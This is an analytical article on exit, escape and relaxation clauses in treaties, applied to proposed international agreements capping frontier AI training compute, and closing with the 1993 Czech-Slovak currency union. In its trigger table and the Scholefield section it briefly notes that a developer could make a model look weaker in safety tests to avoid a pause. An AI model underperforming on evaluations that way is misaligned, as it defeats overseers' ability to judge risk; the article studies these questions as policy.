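# Escape clauses and exit triggers in international AI agreements

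## What exit clauses do and why states want them

An exit clause sets out when and how a party to an international agreement may stop carrying out its obligations. Exit clauses appear in most modern treaties, including ones on trade, human rights, the environment and arms control. Some let a state leave at any time, while others allow it only at fixed intervals or after a particular event. An agreement to limit AI development would need an exit clause too. No binding agreement yet caps frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), so the evidence on how exit clauses work has to come from other fields.

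A government that is unsure how a treaty will turn out is more willing to sign if it can leave later. But its partners can leave too, and a promise that anyone can drop at will is of little use to the states that rely on it. According to Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, a permissive exit clause brings in more states before signature and lets them promise more, but once the treaty is in force, it gives states a reason to leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes burdensome. Even before anyone leaves, states that expect their partners to quit may put less effort into complying. An anticipatory run is a more severe case, in which many actors protect themselves before an exit condition occurs, and their precautions may bring the condition closer.

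### Withdrawal, escape, relaxation and expiry

A withdrawal clause lets one party leave an agreement for good, usually after a notice period, which is the time between announcing the withdrawal and being released from the obligations. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, a state must wait three years after the agreement enters into force for it before giving notice, and its withdrawal takes effect at least a year after the notice.

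An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend or loosen an obligation without leaving the agreement. For example, Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, lets a government raise trade barriers again when imports seriously injure a domestic industry.

A relaxation condition, when met, loosens the limits for all parties at once. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies the term to a compute cap, which limits the computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer may use to train an AI model. An expiry date depends only on the calendar. New START, the American–Russian nuclear arms treaty of 2010, had a ten-year term that could be extended by up to five years.

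When a state withdraws from an agreement, the remaining parties are still bound, whereas relaxing the agreement's limits frees every party. This difference matters a great deal to diplomats but less to a firm that wants to train a larger model. The firm can go ahead if its own state withdraws or if the limits are relaxed, and it has the same reason to prepare in advance for either.

Many of these clauses depend on an exit trigger, or tripwire, which is a condition fixed in advance that permits or causes exit or a change in the limits when it occurs. A trigger is numerical if the condition is a measured quantity crossing a threshold, and automatic if it takes effect without a further decision. For example, some treaties end a state's membership as soon as it ratifies a later agreement. This is one of six types of clause that Helfer found in the handbooks treaty drafters use. GATT's Article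 XIX has a discretionary trigger, because injury to an industry gives the government a right that it may choose not to use. Anyone trying to act ahead of a discretionary trigger therefore has to forecast the government's decision as well as the condition, while an automatic trigger requires forecasting only the condition.

Helfer reports that most withdrawal clauses don't require a state to give reasons for leaving. Arms control treaties are the main exception. They typically require a departing state to cite extraordinary events that endanger its "supreme interests", but the state judges for itself whether such events have happened.

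### When a treaty has no exit clause

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no provision on ending or leaving it, the presumption under Article 56 is that no party may leave without the others' consent. A state can overcome this presumption by showing that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice. According to Helfer, lawyers still dispute which treaties carry such an implied right and whether the presumption reflects customary law.

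Article 62 offers a narrower way out, for a fundamental change of circumstances. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Finke thinks a state outside an AI agreement could cause such a change by gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have. This could plausibly meet the last two conditions, but the first looks hard to meet, because negotiators of an AI treaty would almost certainly discuss outsiders catching up and so would have foreseen it. If they want it to be a ground for leaving, it would be safer to write it into the treaty.

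Article 62 also bars a state from relying on a change that its own breach produced. This bar would not obviously apply to a state that helped to bring about the change through lawful preparation, such as buying equipment that the treaty did not restrict.

Leaving out an exit clause does not reliably keep states in a treaty. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither body's founding treaty gave members an express right to withdraw. They returned within a few years, and the organisations agreed to treat the absences as pauses in participation. Helfer infers from this that closing the exit may not be the best way to promote cooperation. He may well be right about organisations of this kind, where a returning member could pay some of its arrears and take its seat again. But a state that used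 its absence to build something a treaty forbids would still have it when it returned.

### Why an escape clause should cost something

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, use a formal model to argue for flexible commitments. Two governments set their trade barriers in each of a series of periods. Each does best by protecting its own market while the other keeps its market open (payoff D). Mutual openness (P) is the next best outcome, followed by mutual protection (N), and being the only one to keep the bargain (S) is the worst. The payoffs therefore rank D > P > N > S, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Pressure from domestic firms varies randomly from period to period, and the gain from cheating, B = D − P, rises and falls with it. Neither government knows how strong future pressure will be, at home or abroad.

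Suppose there is no escape clause, and a single act of cheating ends cooperation for good. Cooperation then survives every possible shock only if

max B < [δ / (1 − δ)] × (P̄ − N̄)

Here max B is the largest possible temptation, δ is the weight (between 0 and 1) that a government puts on the next period relative to the present one, and P̄ − N̄ is the average gain per period from mutual openness over mutual protection. If the inequality fails, a large enough temptation in a single period ends an agreement that both sides would have liked to keep.

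With an escape clause, a government can cheat for one period if it openly accepts a penalty k, after which both sides go back to cooperating. K is the penalty at which a government is indifferent between using the clause and leaving forever. If k is no greater than K, the government complies when B is below k and uses the clause when B is higher. If k is greater than K, it complies unless B also exceeds K, in which case it leaves.

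This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of the choice of k. K stays at 10, and the temptations in three successive years are 2, 7 and 15.

| Cost of escape (k) | Year 1 (B = 2) | Year 2 (B = 7) | Year 3 (B = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | escapes | escapes | escapes |
| 4 | complies | escapes | escapes |
| 12 | complies | complies | leaves for good |

With a cost of 1, the agreement lasts but hardly constrains anyone, while with a cost of 12 it works well until the bad year and then collapses. Rosendorff and Milner show that governments in this position would agree on a cost between the two. Nobody has to force a government to pay, because paying preserves its reputation. The institution's job is to tell the other members that the government has paid.

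The history of GATT fits the claim that governments use escape clauses more when doing so carries fewer penalties. A government that invoked Article XIX had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation, and governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the antidumping rules, which had no such requirement, more than two thousand times from 1970 on. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two routes also differed in what a government had to show. An antidumping complaint alleges unfair pricing by the exporter, and Article XIX required the strictest proof of injury of any safeguard. Still, the negotiators who created GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), seem to have drawn the same conclusion. They removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of an Article XIX measure so that governments would use it more.

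Arms control treaties rarely contain escape clauses in this sense. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer domestic shocks in arms control because the public and interest groups are less organised than in trade. A cap on AI training would be unusual among arms control agreements because many firms have money at stake in frontier AI. Finke expects these firms to put substantial effort into satisfying a relaxation condition, whatever its intent. Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning therefore implies that an AI treaty might need an escape clause more than a missile treaty does.

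The model assumes that shocks come from outside and that no player can create one, which is an important weakness here. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* criticizes this assumption in the wider literature and lets interested parties generate the political pressure themselves, with the escape clause as one application. If firms can raise B themselves, the government incurs k while the firms collect much of the gain. A level of k that suits random shocks could then be too low.

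### Notice periods, and how often states leave

A withdrawal clause constrains a departing state mainly by making it wait. The state stays bound during the notice period, and its partners can use those months to bargain or prepare. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why such clauses should attract members. The right to leave insures a state against a change in conditions or the departure of others, and a long notice period protects it against sudden opportunism by its partners.

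That paper takes the point about long notice from Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), which relates a treaty's exit terms to the problem the treaty is meant to solve. For example, the parties may be tempted to cheat on each other, or a government may later want to go back on its own promise. Koremenos's later book, *The Continent of International Law* (2016), argues that details such as the length of notice, or whether a state needs approval to use an escape clause, keep flexibility from undermining the cooperation it is meant to support. Finke compares the four months' notice he proposes for an AI agreement with the notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. It falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten were at least as long.

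States do use these clauses. Helfer counted 1,547 denunciations and withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year. His database covers treaties that opened for signature from 1900 onwards. It leaves out bilateral treaties, treaties without an express exit clause, and notices that states revoked before they took effect. The count therefore excludes Indonesia's departure from the UN.

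The number of exits rose unevenly over the period. Helfer warns that this may only reflect the growing number of states and treaties, and he could not tell from his data whether a few states account for most of the exits. He concludes that exit is infrequent but a regular part of treaty practice. The total covers treaties of every kind, including minor ones, so it is a poor guide to how often states abandon major security agreements.

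### A numerical trigger in ordinary use: the WTO farm safeguard

Article 5 of the WTO's *Agreement on Agriculture* contains an escape clause with numerical triggers. When members converted their import quotas and similar barriers on farm goods into ordinary tariffs, they could reserve the right to use a "special safeguard" for the products concerned by marking them "SSG" in their schedules of commitments. A government may charge an additional duty on such a product if imports rise above a volume trigger or if a shipment's price falls below a price trigger, but it may not use both triggers at once.

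The volume trigger starts from average imports over the three preceding years for which data exist. It multiplies that average by a factor that depends on imports' share of the domestic market in those years.

| Imports as a share of domestic consumption | Base trigger, as a share of average imports |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | 125% |
| Over 10% and up to 30% | 110% |
| Over 30% | 105% |

The government then adds the latest annual change in domestic consumption, in tonnes. The result may never be lower than 105% of average imports.

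Suppose a country imported an average of 100,000 tonnes of a product a year and consumed 500,000. The import share is 20%, so the multiplier is 110%. If consumption grew by 4,000 tonnes in the latest year, the trigger is 1.10 × 100,000 + 4,000 = 114,000 tonnes. If consumption fell by 8,000 tonnes instead, the formula would give 102,000, so the floor of 105,000 would apply.

Once imports pass 114,000 tonnes, the government may add an extra duty of up to one third of the ordinary duty. With an ordinary duty of 30%, the total can reach 40%. The extra duty can last only until the end of the year in which the government imposes it.

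The price trigger compares each shipment's price with a trigger price, which is the product's average reference price for 1986 to 1988. A shortfall of up to 10% brings no extra duty. The extra duty is 30% of any shortfall between 10% and 40% of the trigger price, and the rate is higher on anything beyond 40%. If the trigger price is $200 a tonne and a shipment is priced at $150, the shortfall is $50. The first $20 carries no extra duty, and the duty on the remaining $30 is 30%, or $9 a tonne.

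Exporters are not allowed to retaliate against a safeguard that follows these rules. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, k, the penalty for using the escape clause, is close to zero, so the limits on the size and length of the duty have to deter overuse instead.

A shipment is exempt from the volume-based duty if it was already on its way, under a contract settled before the government imposed the duty. The government may, however, count it towards the following year's volume. The exemption is fair to traders who could not have foreseen the duty, but it also rewards traders who see it coming and ship early. Suppose imports stand at 110,000 tonnes in October and importers can see the customs figures. Each has a reason to sign and ship now, and every cargo that lands before the end of the year moves the total closer to the 114,000-tonne trigger. Counting the exempt cargoes next year offsets only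 part of the advantage, since a duty triggered then would fall on everyone importing at that time, including traders who never rushed. The incentive is small because the duty adds at most ten percentage points and lasts only for the rest of the year.

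## Exit terms in existing and proposed AI agreements

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty, but Article 35 lets a party denounce it at any time without giving a reason. The party's obligations end on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period. The convention sets no limit on the computation a developer may use, so leaving it would not allow anyone to train a larger model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the convention among international efforts that many researchers consider insufficient, because many of those efforts rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

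Other recent initiatives give states even less to withdraw from. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The next exchange is due by November, when Shenzhen hosts the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Either government can end the dialogue by not attending. The San Francisco Declaration on AI is non-binding, so it needs no exit clause. China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025. If its charter has no withdrawal clause, the presumption against withdrawal in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention applies.

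Limits on frontier AI, and terms for leaving them, exist only in proposals.

### The MIRI draft: a state may leave, but without its chips

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. Its staff want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. The draft has two versions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, creates an international agency with a 15-seat council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives control to an Executive Council that at first has only two members, the United States and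 China. Article XV, which covers withdrawal, is almost the same in both.

MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, gives the current thresholds:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

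The limit on clusters supports the limit on training, because a developer with one unmonitored cluster just under the cluster limit could not quickly complete a banned run. At full theoretical speed, 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Developers already train models with far more compute than the ban allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI counts about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The annotations on *If Anyone Builds It* describe the numbers as best guesses that need further study.

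Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, so developers have no set date when they can count on resuming. A state that wants to be free of the limits must either persuade the others to lift them or withdraw.

To withdraw, a state must decide that extraordinary events related to the agreement's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state judges this for itself, as in the arms control treaties that use the same test. Article XV doesn't require it to describe the events.

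The state must then give 12 months' notice, the same as under the Outer Space Treaty and longer than the 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those months, it must cooperate with inspectors so that they can certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable every chip cluster above the 16-chip limit and its equipment for making advanced chips. This includes chips used only to run existing models, a use the agreement allows. Scher and colleagues write that these duties go beyond what they readily found in past withdrawal clauses.

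Leaving also does not protect a state from attack. Article XII permits "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they may sabotage AI projects through cyber operations, seize chips or bomb data centres. The acting state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the council reviews the action. Members promise not to retaliate against measured protective actions. A state that has left is no longer bound by that promise, so a strike on its territory could escalate more easily than a strike on a member.

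These terms make lawful withdrawal pointless for a government that wants to build superintelligence. Giving notice would announce its plans and lose it its chips, while breaking the rules without notice would let it keep them for as long as it could avoid detection or resist pressure. Article XII applies either way. Article XV is useful mainly to a government that has some other grievance, such as the intrusiveness of inspections, and is willing to give up most of its AI hardware. Rosendorff and Milner's argument about escape clauses seems to apply here. When the lawful way out is too burdensome, a government under strong enough pressure breaks the agreement instead.

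In the version with a two-member council, an amendment takes effect once the United States and China agree on it, and other members may only make recommendations. A smaller state that dislikes the new terms can withdraw only if it gives up its chips. The website version protects smaller states better because any member can block an amendment.

Neither version sets a definite condition for relaxing the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limits might end once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored AI project, but leave the details open. The agreement's technical body decides whether to raise the thresholds, but the United States and China can each veto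 its decisions, so either government could keep the limits in place on its own.

### Objections to the MIRI terms

In their report, Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that breakout time might be too short because the agreement lets existing chips survive in monitored facilities. Breakout time is how long a state needs, after deciding to stop complying, to obtain what the agreement forbids. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving others plenty of time to intervene. The drafters are optimistic that strong verification and a will to enforce the agreement would be enough, and they want people to keep the benefits of existing models. Their reply depends heavily on enforcement, because the objection is about a state that ignores Article XV, which lengthens breakout time for states that follow it.

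A reader of the report raised a more political objection in public discussion, calling the withdrawal terms half-finished and asking which superpower would hand over power it could never take back. A member of the drafting team replied that the team had no particular expertise in this area, and expressed little confidence in the specific terms. The drafter still didn't expect withdrawal to be tempting. In a world where leaders feared superintelligence enough to sign, members would have access to chips for running existing models, while outsiders would have no chips or would risk having their projects disrupted. The drafter thought this general situation would discourage withdrawal more than the wording of the agreement would.

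This defence of the agreement is reasonable for the day states sign it but weaker for later years, because a withdrawal clause matters most when a government has changed its mind about the danger. A new leader who thinks the risk was exaggerated might see the remaining members' chips as a reason to compete. In the same discussions, an advocate of controlled AI development rather than a halt said that war games of such regimes often ended in breakdown. This is an anecdote, not a published result, but it supports the same concern.

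The drafters themselves concede that barriers to leaving are hard to build, and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and accepted the sanctions that followed. They describe three stronger barriers that negotiators could add:

- The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's.
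- Manufacturers could build locks into new chips that need regular approval from several governments, which could then stop approving the chips of a state that left.
- Members could place important data centres in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them.

Article XV depends on the departing state's cooperation, but all of these measures would work without it. They would also give governments new reasons to act quickly. A government that expected its rival to use a kill switch in a crisis might try to remove the switch first, or keep some older chips without locks. The drafters left these measures out of their text and chose what they call minimal deterrence.

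### Finke's conditions for loosening a cap

Finke concentrates on how the limits should loosen for everyone, and treats individual withdrawal as a safety valve. He imagines that the NATO countries and China sign a compute cap while some weaker but still capable states stay outside. No member can switch off another's data centres, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement is a loss of reputation. He then judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria:

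- **Accuracy:** whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when interested parties try to meet it or block it artificially.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its assessment of AI changes.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition has come about, from evidence they all trust.
- **Precedent:** whether a similar condition has worked in earlier agreements.

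The list is in his order of importance, which depends on his assumptions about the signatories. He supposes that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and also expect AI to bring large economic gains. Such governments would care most about loosening the cap at the right time. He also assumes American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and thinks a larger lead would shift the balance further towards accuracy.

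He grades seven options:

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
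| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are one author's judgement, and they are not quite consistent. For example, he rates the precedent for having no relaxation condition as low in the text but medium in the table. His explanations for the grades are more useful because they show how people could game each condition.

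A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but developers who expect no renewal can spend the last years preparing to scale up, and everyone who wants to influence the decision knows when to lobby. If the condition is based on incidents, someone who wants the cap to stay could cause them deliberately. One database that Finke cites counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. Few incidents under a cap would also be weak evidence of what would happen without one. If the cap loosens only when a global AI project exists, any state whose membership is required can keep the cap in force by refusing to join.

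Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's readiness for AI, is the only option with high accuracy, but it is also the hardest to turn into a test. Members could ask a council of experts whether the danger had fallen far enough, but governments might disagree with the council about which dangers count. Members could instead use a technical result as the test, such as an AI model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful output.

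Finke's example of such a test shows that whoever chooses the testers and the time allowed would in effect control the trigger. In one study, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a model. Many made it produce harmful output in some of the ten test cases, but none did so in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A cap that loosened when no tester succeeded in all ten would have loosened after the first test but not after the public one.

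Finke therefore recommends that states postpone the choice. They would adopt the cap for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it in that time. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. They would need the members' approval, because Finke doesn't want the organisation to impose conditions that are too lax or too strict. If the members couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke models this on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they accepted binding cuts. Unlike the convention, his proposal would impose restrictions from the start.

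The proposal is weakest when negotiations fail. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a government that wants the cap to end can reject every proposed condition and wait. Meanwhile, its firms can build data centres in time for the known end date. Finke's criticism of fixed time limits then applies to his recommendation. He suggests letting a smaller group of members approve the conditions, which would stop a single government from blocking them, but the remaining members would have to accept being outvoted on a matter of national security.

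### Why Finke chose four months

Finke bases his notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. He takes the cap to be roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre of about a gigawatt is 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four months, which is the figure he uses.

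Suppose a member detects the construction at once and gives notice the same day. With a four-month notice period, it is free to train at about the time the outsider could finish building. With a 12-month period, the outsider could train for eight months while the member waited. The speed of detection matters as much as the length of notice. If the member discovers the site two months late, a four-month notice period leaves it free to train in month six, and the outsider could already have been training since month four.

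Finke points out that construction times may fall, and that the calculation assumes members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's purchases. Whether four or 12 months is long enough also depends on what the members have ready when they leave, which a later section covers.

Finke's notice period is short so that a departing member can stay ahead of an outsider, while MIRI's is long so that inspectors have time to remove the departing member's chips. A treaty can't easily do both, because under MIRI's terms a member that left because an outsider was racing ahead would have to give up the hardware it needed to respond. MIRI proposes keeping chips away from such an outsider, and using sanctions or force if that fails.

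Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no capable state stayed outside the agreement. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the disputes over withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is a strange example, because it let any party end the agreement on two years' notice after an initial term. The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with his ranking, which places sovereignty second, because he grades an agreement with no relaxation condition low on sovereignty. A government might want to leave for reasons unrelated to outside states, such as a belief that another member was cheating. Without a withdrawal clause, it would have to argue over Articles 56 and 62 of the Vienna Convention or walk out.

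### A treaty that pauses only when it finds danger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty whose trigger imposes limits on development instead of releasing parties from them, as exit triggers usually do. A compute threshold determines which models need close oversight. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set that threshold and examine the models above it at intervals during development. Development may continue unless the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, in which case work on that model must pause. The member states are responsible for enforcing the pause.

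The proposal does not fully settle who bears the burden of proof. Developers must convince the institutes that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but a pause follows only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If the evidence were too weak to show whether the risk is acceptable, a company would read the rule as permission to continue, while a cautious institute might read it as grounds for a pause.

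Such cases are likely because the tests are unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science. Small changes in how testers phrase their questions can alter the results considerably, and the UK institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help anyone cause harm. For example, a model can answer questions about biology without enabling a novice to make a weapon. A company facing a pause could therefore always argue that its model's test results don't show that the model is dangerous.

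National interest complicates the decision further. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, for reasons of security and access, so other governments would have to accept its results. The institute would then have to decide whether to stop its own country's leading firm while foreign firms continued.

The treaty's listed provisions include no right of withdrawal and no test for ending a pause. Withdrawal would fall under the Vienna Convention's default rules unless negotiators added a clause. The missing test may matter more in practice, since a developer needs to know what evidence would let it resume. Presumably the developer must satisfy the institute that stopped it, which makes the institute's choice of tests even more important.

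### Miotti and Wasil's compute cap: a short notice period and no surrender of chips

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty that prohibits AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same threshold as MIRI's ban, and requires safeguards for those above 10²¹. Members meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti and Wasil expect them to lower as better algorithms make the same amount of computation more powerful.

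Lifting the ban depends on an international agency that members would still have to create. Article VI commits them to negotiate its creation, and the agency may lift the ban if it acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The same agency would do the research, judge the evidence and, if satisfied, build the systems. If its researchers were ambitious, it would have a reason to find the evidence compelling. But a government that wanted a permanent ban could drag out the negotiations to create the agency.

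The withdrawal clause closely follows the arms control pattern. A state invokes its supreme interests, explains the extraordinary events in a notice to the UN Secretary-General, and leaves six months later. Unlike Article XV of the MIRI draft, this text requires the explanation, but nobody can reject it. The departing state also keeps its chips. It would have reported its hardware under the treaty, but it could spend the six months preparing a training run and start it on the day it left.

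The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second state ratified it. Two countries with no frontier developers could therefore bring it into force while the states that have them remained outside. Members worried about those outsiders could then invoke the withdrawal clause from the start, which is the situation Finke has in mind.

### Who controls each trigger, and who gains by moving first

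The drafts differ in who decides that a trigger has occurred, and in what somebody could gain by preparing for it.

| Trigger | Who decides | How somebody could manipulate it | What early action gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal under MIRI's Article XV | The departing state | Claim a vague emergency | Hidden chips escape surrender |
| Withdrawal in Finke's proposal | The departing state | Help an outsider obtain chips | A data centre ready after four months |
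| End of Finke's five-year term | The members together | Refuse every proposed condition | Capacity ready on a known date |
| Pause in the treaty of Scholefield and colleagues | National safety institutes | Make a model look weaker in tests | Training finished before the next audit |
| Withdrawal in Miotti and Wasil's treaty | The departing state | Describe ordinary rivalry as an emergency | A training run prepared during the six months |
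| Lifting of Miotti and Wasil's ban | The new agency | Select favourable evidence | Influence over the agency's research |

None of these exits is automatic, since even Finke's fixed term ends in a decision about whether to extend. That probably discourages a rush to prepare for an exit, because preparation is expensive and the exit may not happen. But having a decision to make also gives firms something to lobby for. In Finke's scenario, a chip maker that sold to a state outside the agreement would earn money and strengthen the argument for ending the cap at home.

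The numbers in the drafts mostly determine what is forbidden, and only indirectly when a party may leave, but they can still be manipulated. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, although developers now commonly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Read literally, this definition might exclude a run that used only smaller formats. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Under that rule, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations, equivalent to about half as many 16-bit operations, counts as the full 2 × 10²⁴ and is illegal.

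A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 3.7 × 10²² in three years, well below the ban's threshold. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. Without restrictions on research, a developer could get much of what it wanted from a relaxed cap by waiting, unless members kept lowering the cap.

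The MIRI draft also gives firms that expect the agreement a strong reason to finish their largest training runs before it takes effect. Models trained before then remain usable, and their owners may continue training them up to 10²³ FLOP. The draft allows this because many such models are already public and nobody can recall them.

Notice periods can start a race among member states to give notice. Suppose that two rivals belong to an agreement with four months' notice. If the first gives notice on 1 January, it is free on 1 May. If the second waits until 1 March to be sure that its rival is serious, it is free only on 1 July, two months later than the first. It therefore has a reason to give notice immediately, perhaps even on a rumour. Under Finke's terms or Miotti and Wasil's, a state loses little by taking this precaution, since it keeps its hardware and goes on complying until the period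 ends. Under MIRI's terms, it would have to start giving up its chips. These harsh terms should discourage precautionary notices, provided that each state believes its rivals will really hand over their chips.

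## The Czech–Slovak currency union of 1993: four exit conditions and a run

When Czechoslovakia split on 1 January 1993, the Czech Republic and Slovakia kept the Czechoslovak crown as a common currency. Either government could leave this currency union if one of four conditions occurred, three of which had numerical thresholds. The governments planned to keep the union for at least six months, but it lasted less than six weeks. Throughout that time, savers, firms and foreign banks were selling crowns or moving them to the Czech Republic.

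### Why two separating states kept one currency

The split followed the June 1992 elections. Czech voters chose a centre-right coalition under Václav Klaus, who wanted rapid market reform, while Slovak voters chose Vladimír Mečiar's nationalist movement, which wanted slower change. The two leaders could not agree on a federal government, and the central bank and the currency were among their main disputes. According to Surga's history of the Czech currency, *České bankovky a mince 1993–2012*, once Klaus and Mečiar agreed in August to divide the state, the only question was when the currencies would separate.

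The two governments kept the shared crown for the time being mainly to protect trade. In 1992, Slovakia sent 46% of its exports to the Czech Republic and bought 31% of Czech exports. In *Costs and Benefits of Monetary Disintegration*, Šmídková, an economist at the Czech National Bank, puts the loss from a 30% fall in this trade at 4% of Czech output and 8% of Slovak output. Both governments had just seen trade collapse along with the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, the Soviet-led trading bloc. Šmídková writes that many expected a sudden switch to two inconvertible currencies to have similar consequences.

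There was also a practical reason to wait. Surga reports that the Czech side would not have enough new notes and coins before July 1993. For a while, planners at the federal central bank used 31 July as their working date for the separation.

Klaus and Mečiar signed the currency agreement on 29 October 1992. Its preamble presents the common currency as a condition for a smooth transition to separate ones, so the union was temporary from the start. The governor and two senior officials from each new central bank would form a Monetary Committee to run it. The committee decided by simple majority, but each state had three votes. If a vote was tied, the two governors had to work out what to do next.

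### The four conditions

Šmídková calls the exit conditions "escape clauses", but they gave a right to leave for good, so they were withdrawal clauses with exit triggers. She words two of them differently from Fidrmuc and Horváth (1998), in *Stability of Monetary Unions*. The agreement itself, which appears in Slovakia's official collection of laws as Zbierka zákonov's *Dohoda medzi vládou Slovenskej republiky a vládou Českej republiky o menovom usporiadaní* (1993), lets either party withdraw in any of these cases:

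1. The current deficit of one party's state or public budgets exceeds 10% of budget revenue.
2. One party's foreign exchange reserves fall below the value of a month's imports in convertible currencies, which endangers the stability and internal convertibility of the crown.
3. Speculative capital moves from one republic to the other on a scale that fundamentally affects the banking system, meaning more than 5% of total bank deposits.
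4. The Monetary Committee fails to agree on a fundamental question, such as the exchange rate, interest rates or the volume of central bank lending to commercial banks.

Šmídková describes the reserves trigger as a fall larger than a month's imports, but in the agreement it is a level below a month's imports. If a country imports $500 million of goods a month and its reserves drop from $900 million to $450 million, the fall is too small to meet her version of the condition, but the remaining reserves are low enough to meet the real one. Fidrmuc and Horváth correctly describe a level, but they omit that only imports paid for in convertible currencies count. Counting all imports would roughly double the Slovak threshold, because about half of Slovakia's imports came from the Czech Republic and Slovak firms paid for them in crowns.

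Šmídková describes the budget condition in terms of annual revenue, and Fidrmuc and Horváth in terms of budgeted revenue. The agreement contains neither "annual" nor "budgeted", which leaves open whether a government could compare one month's deficit with that month's revenue or had to wait for the year's accounts.

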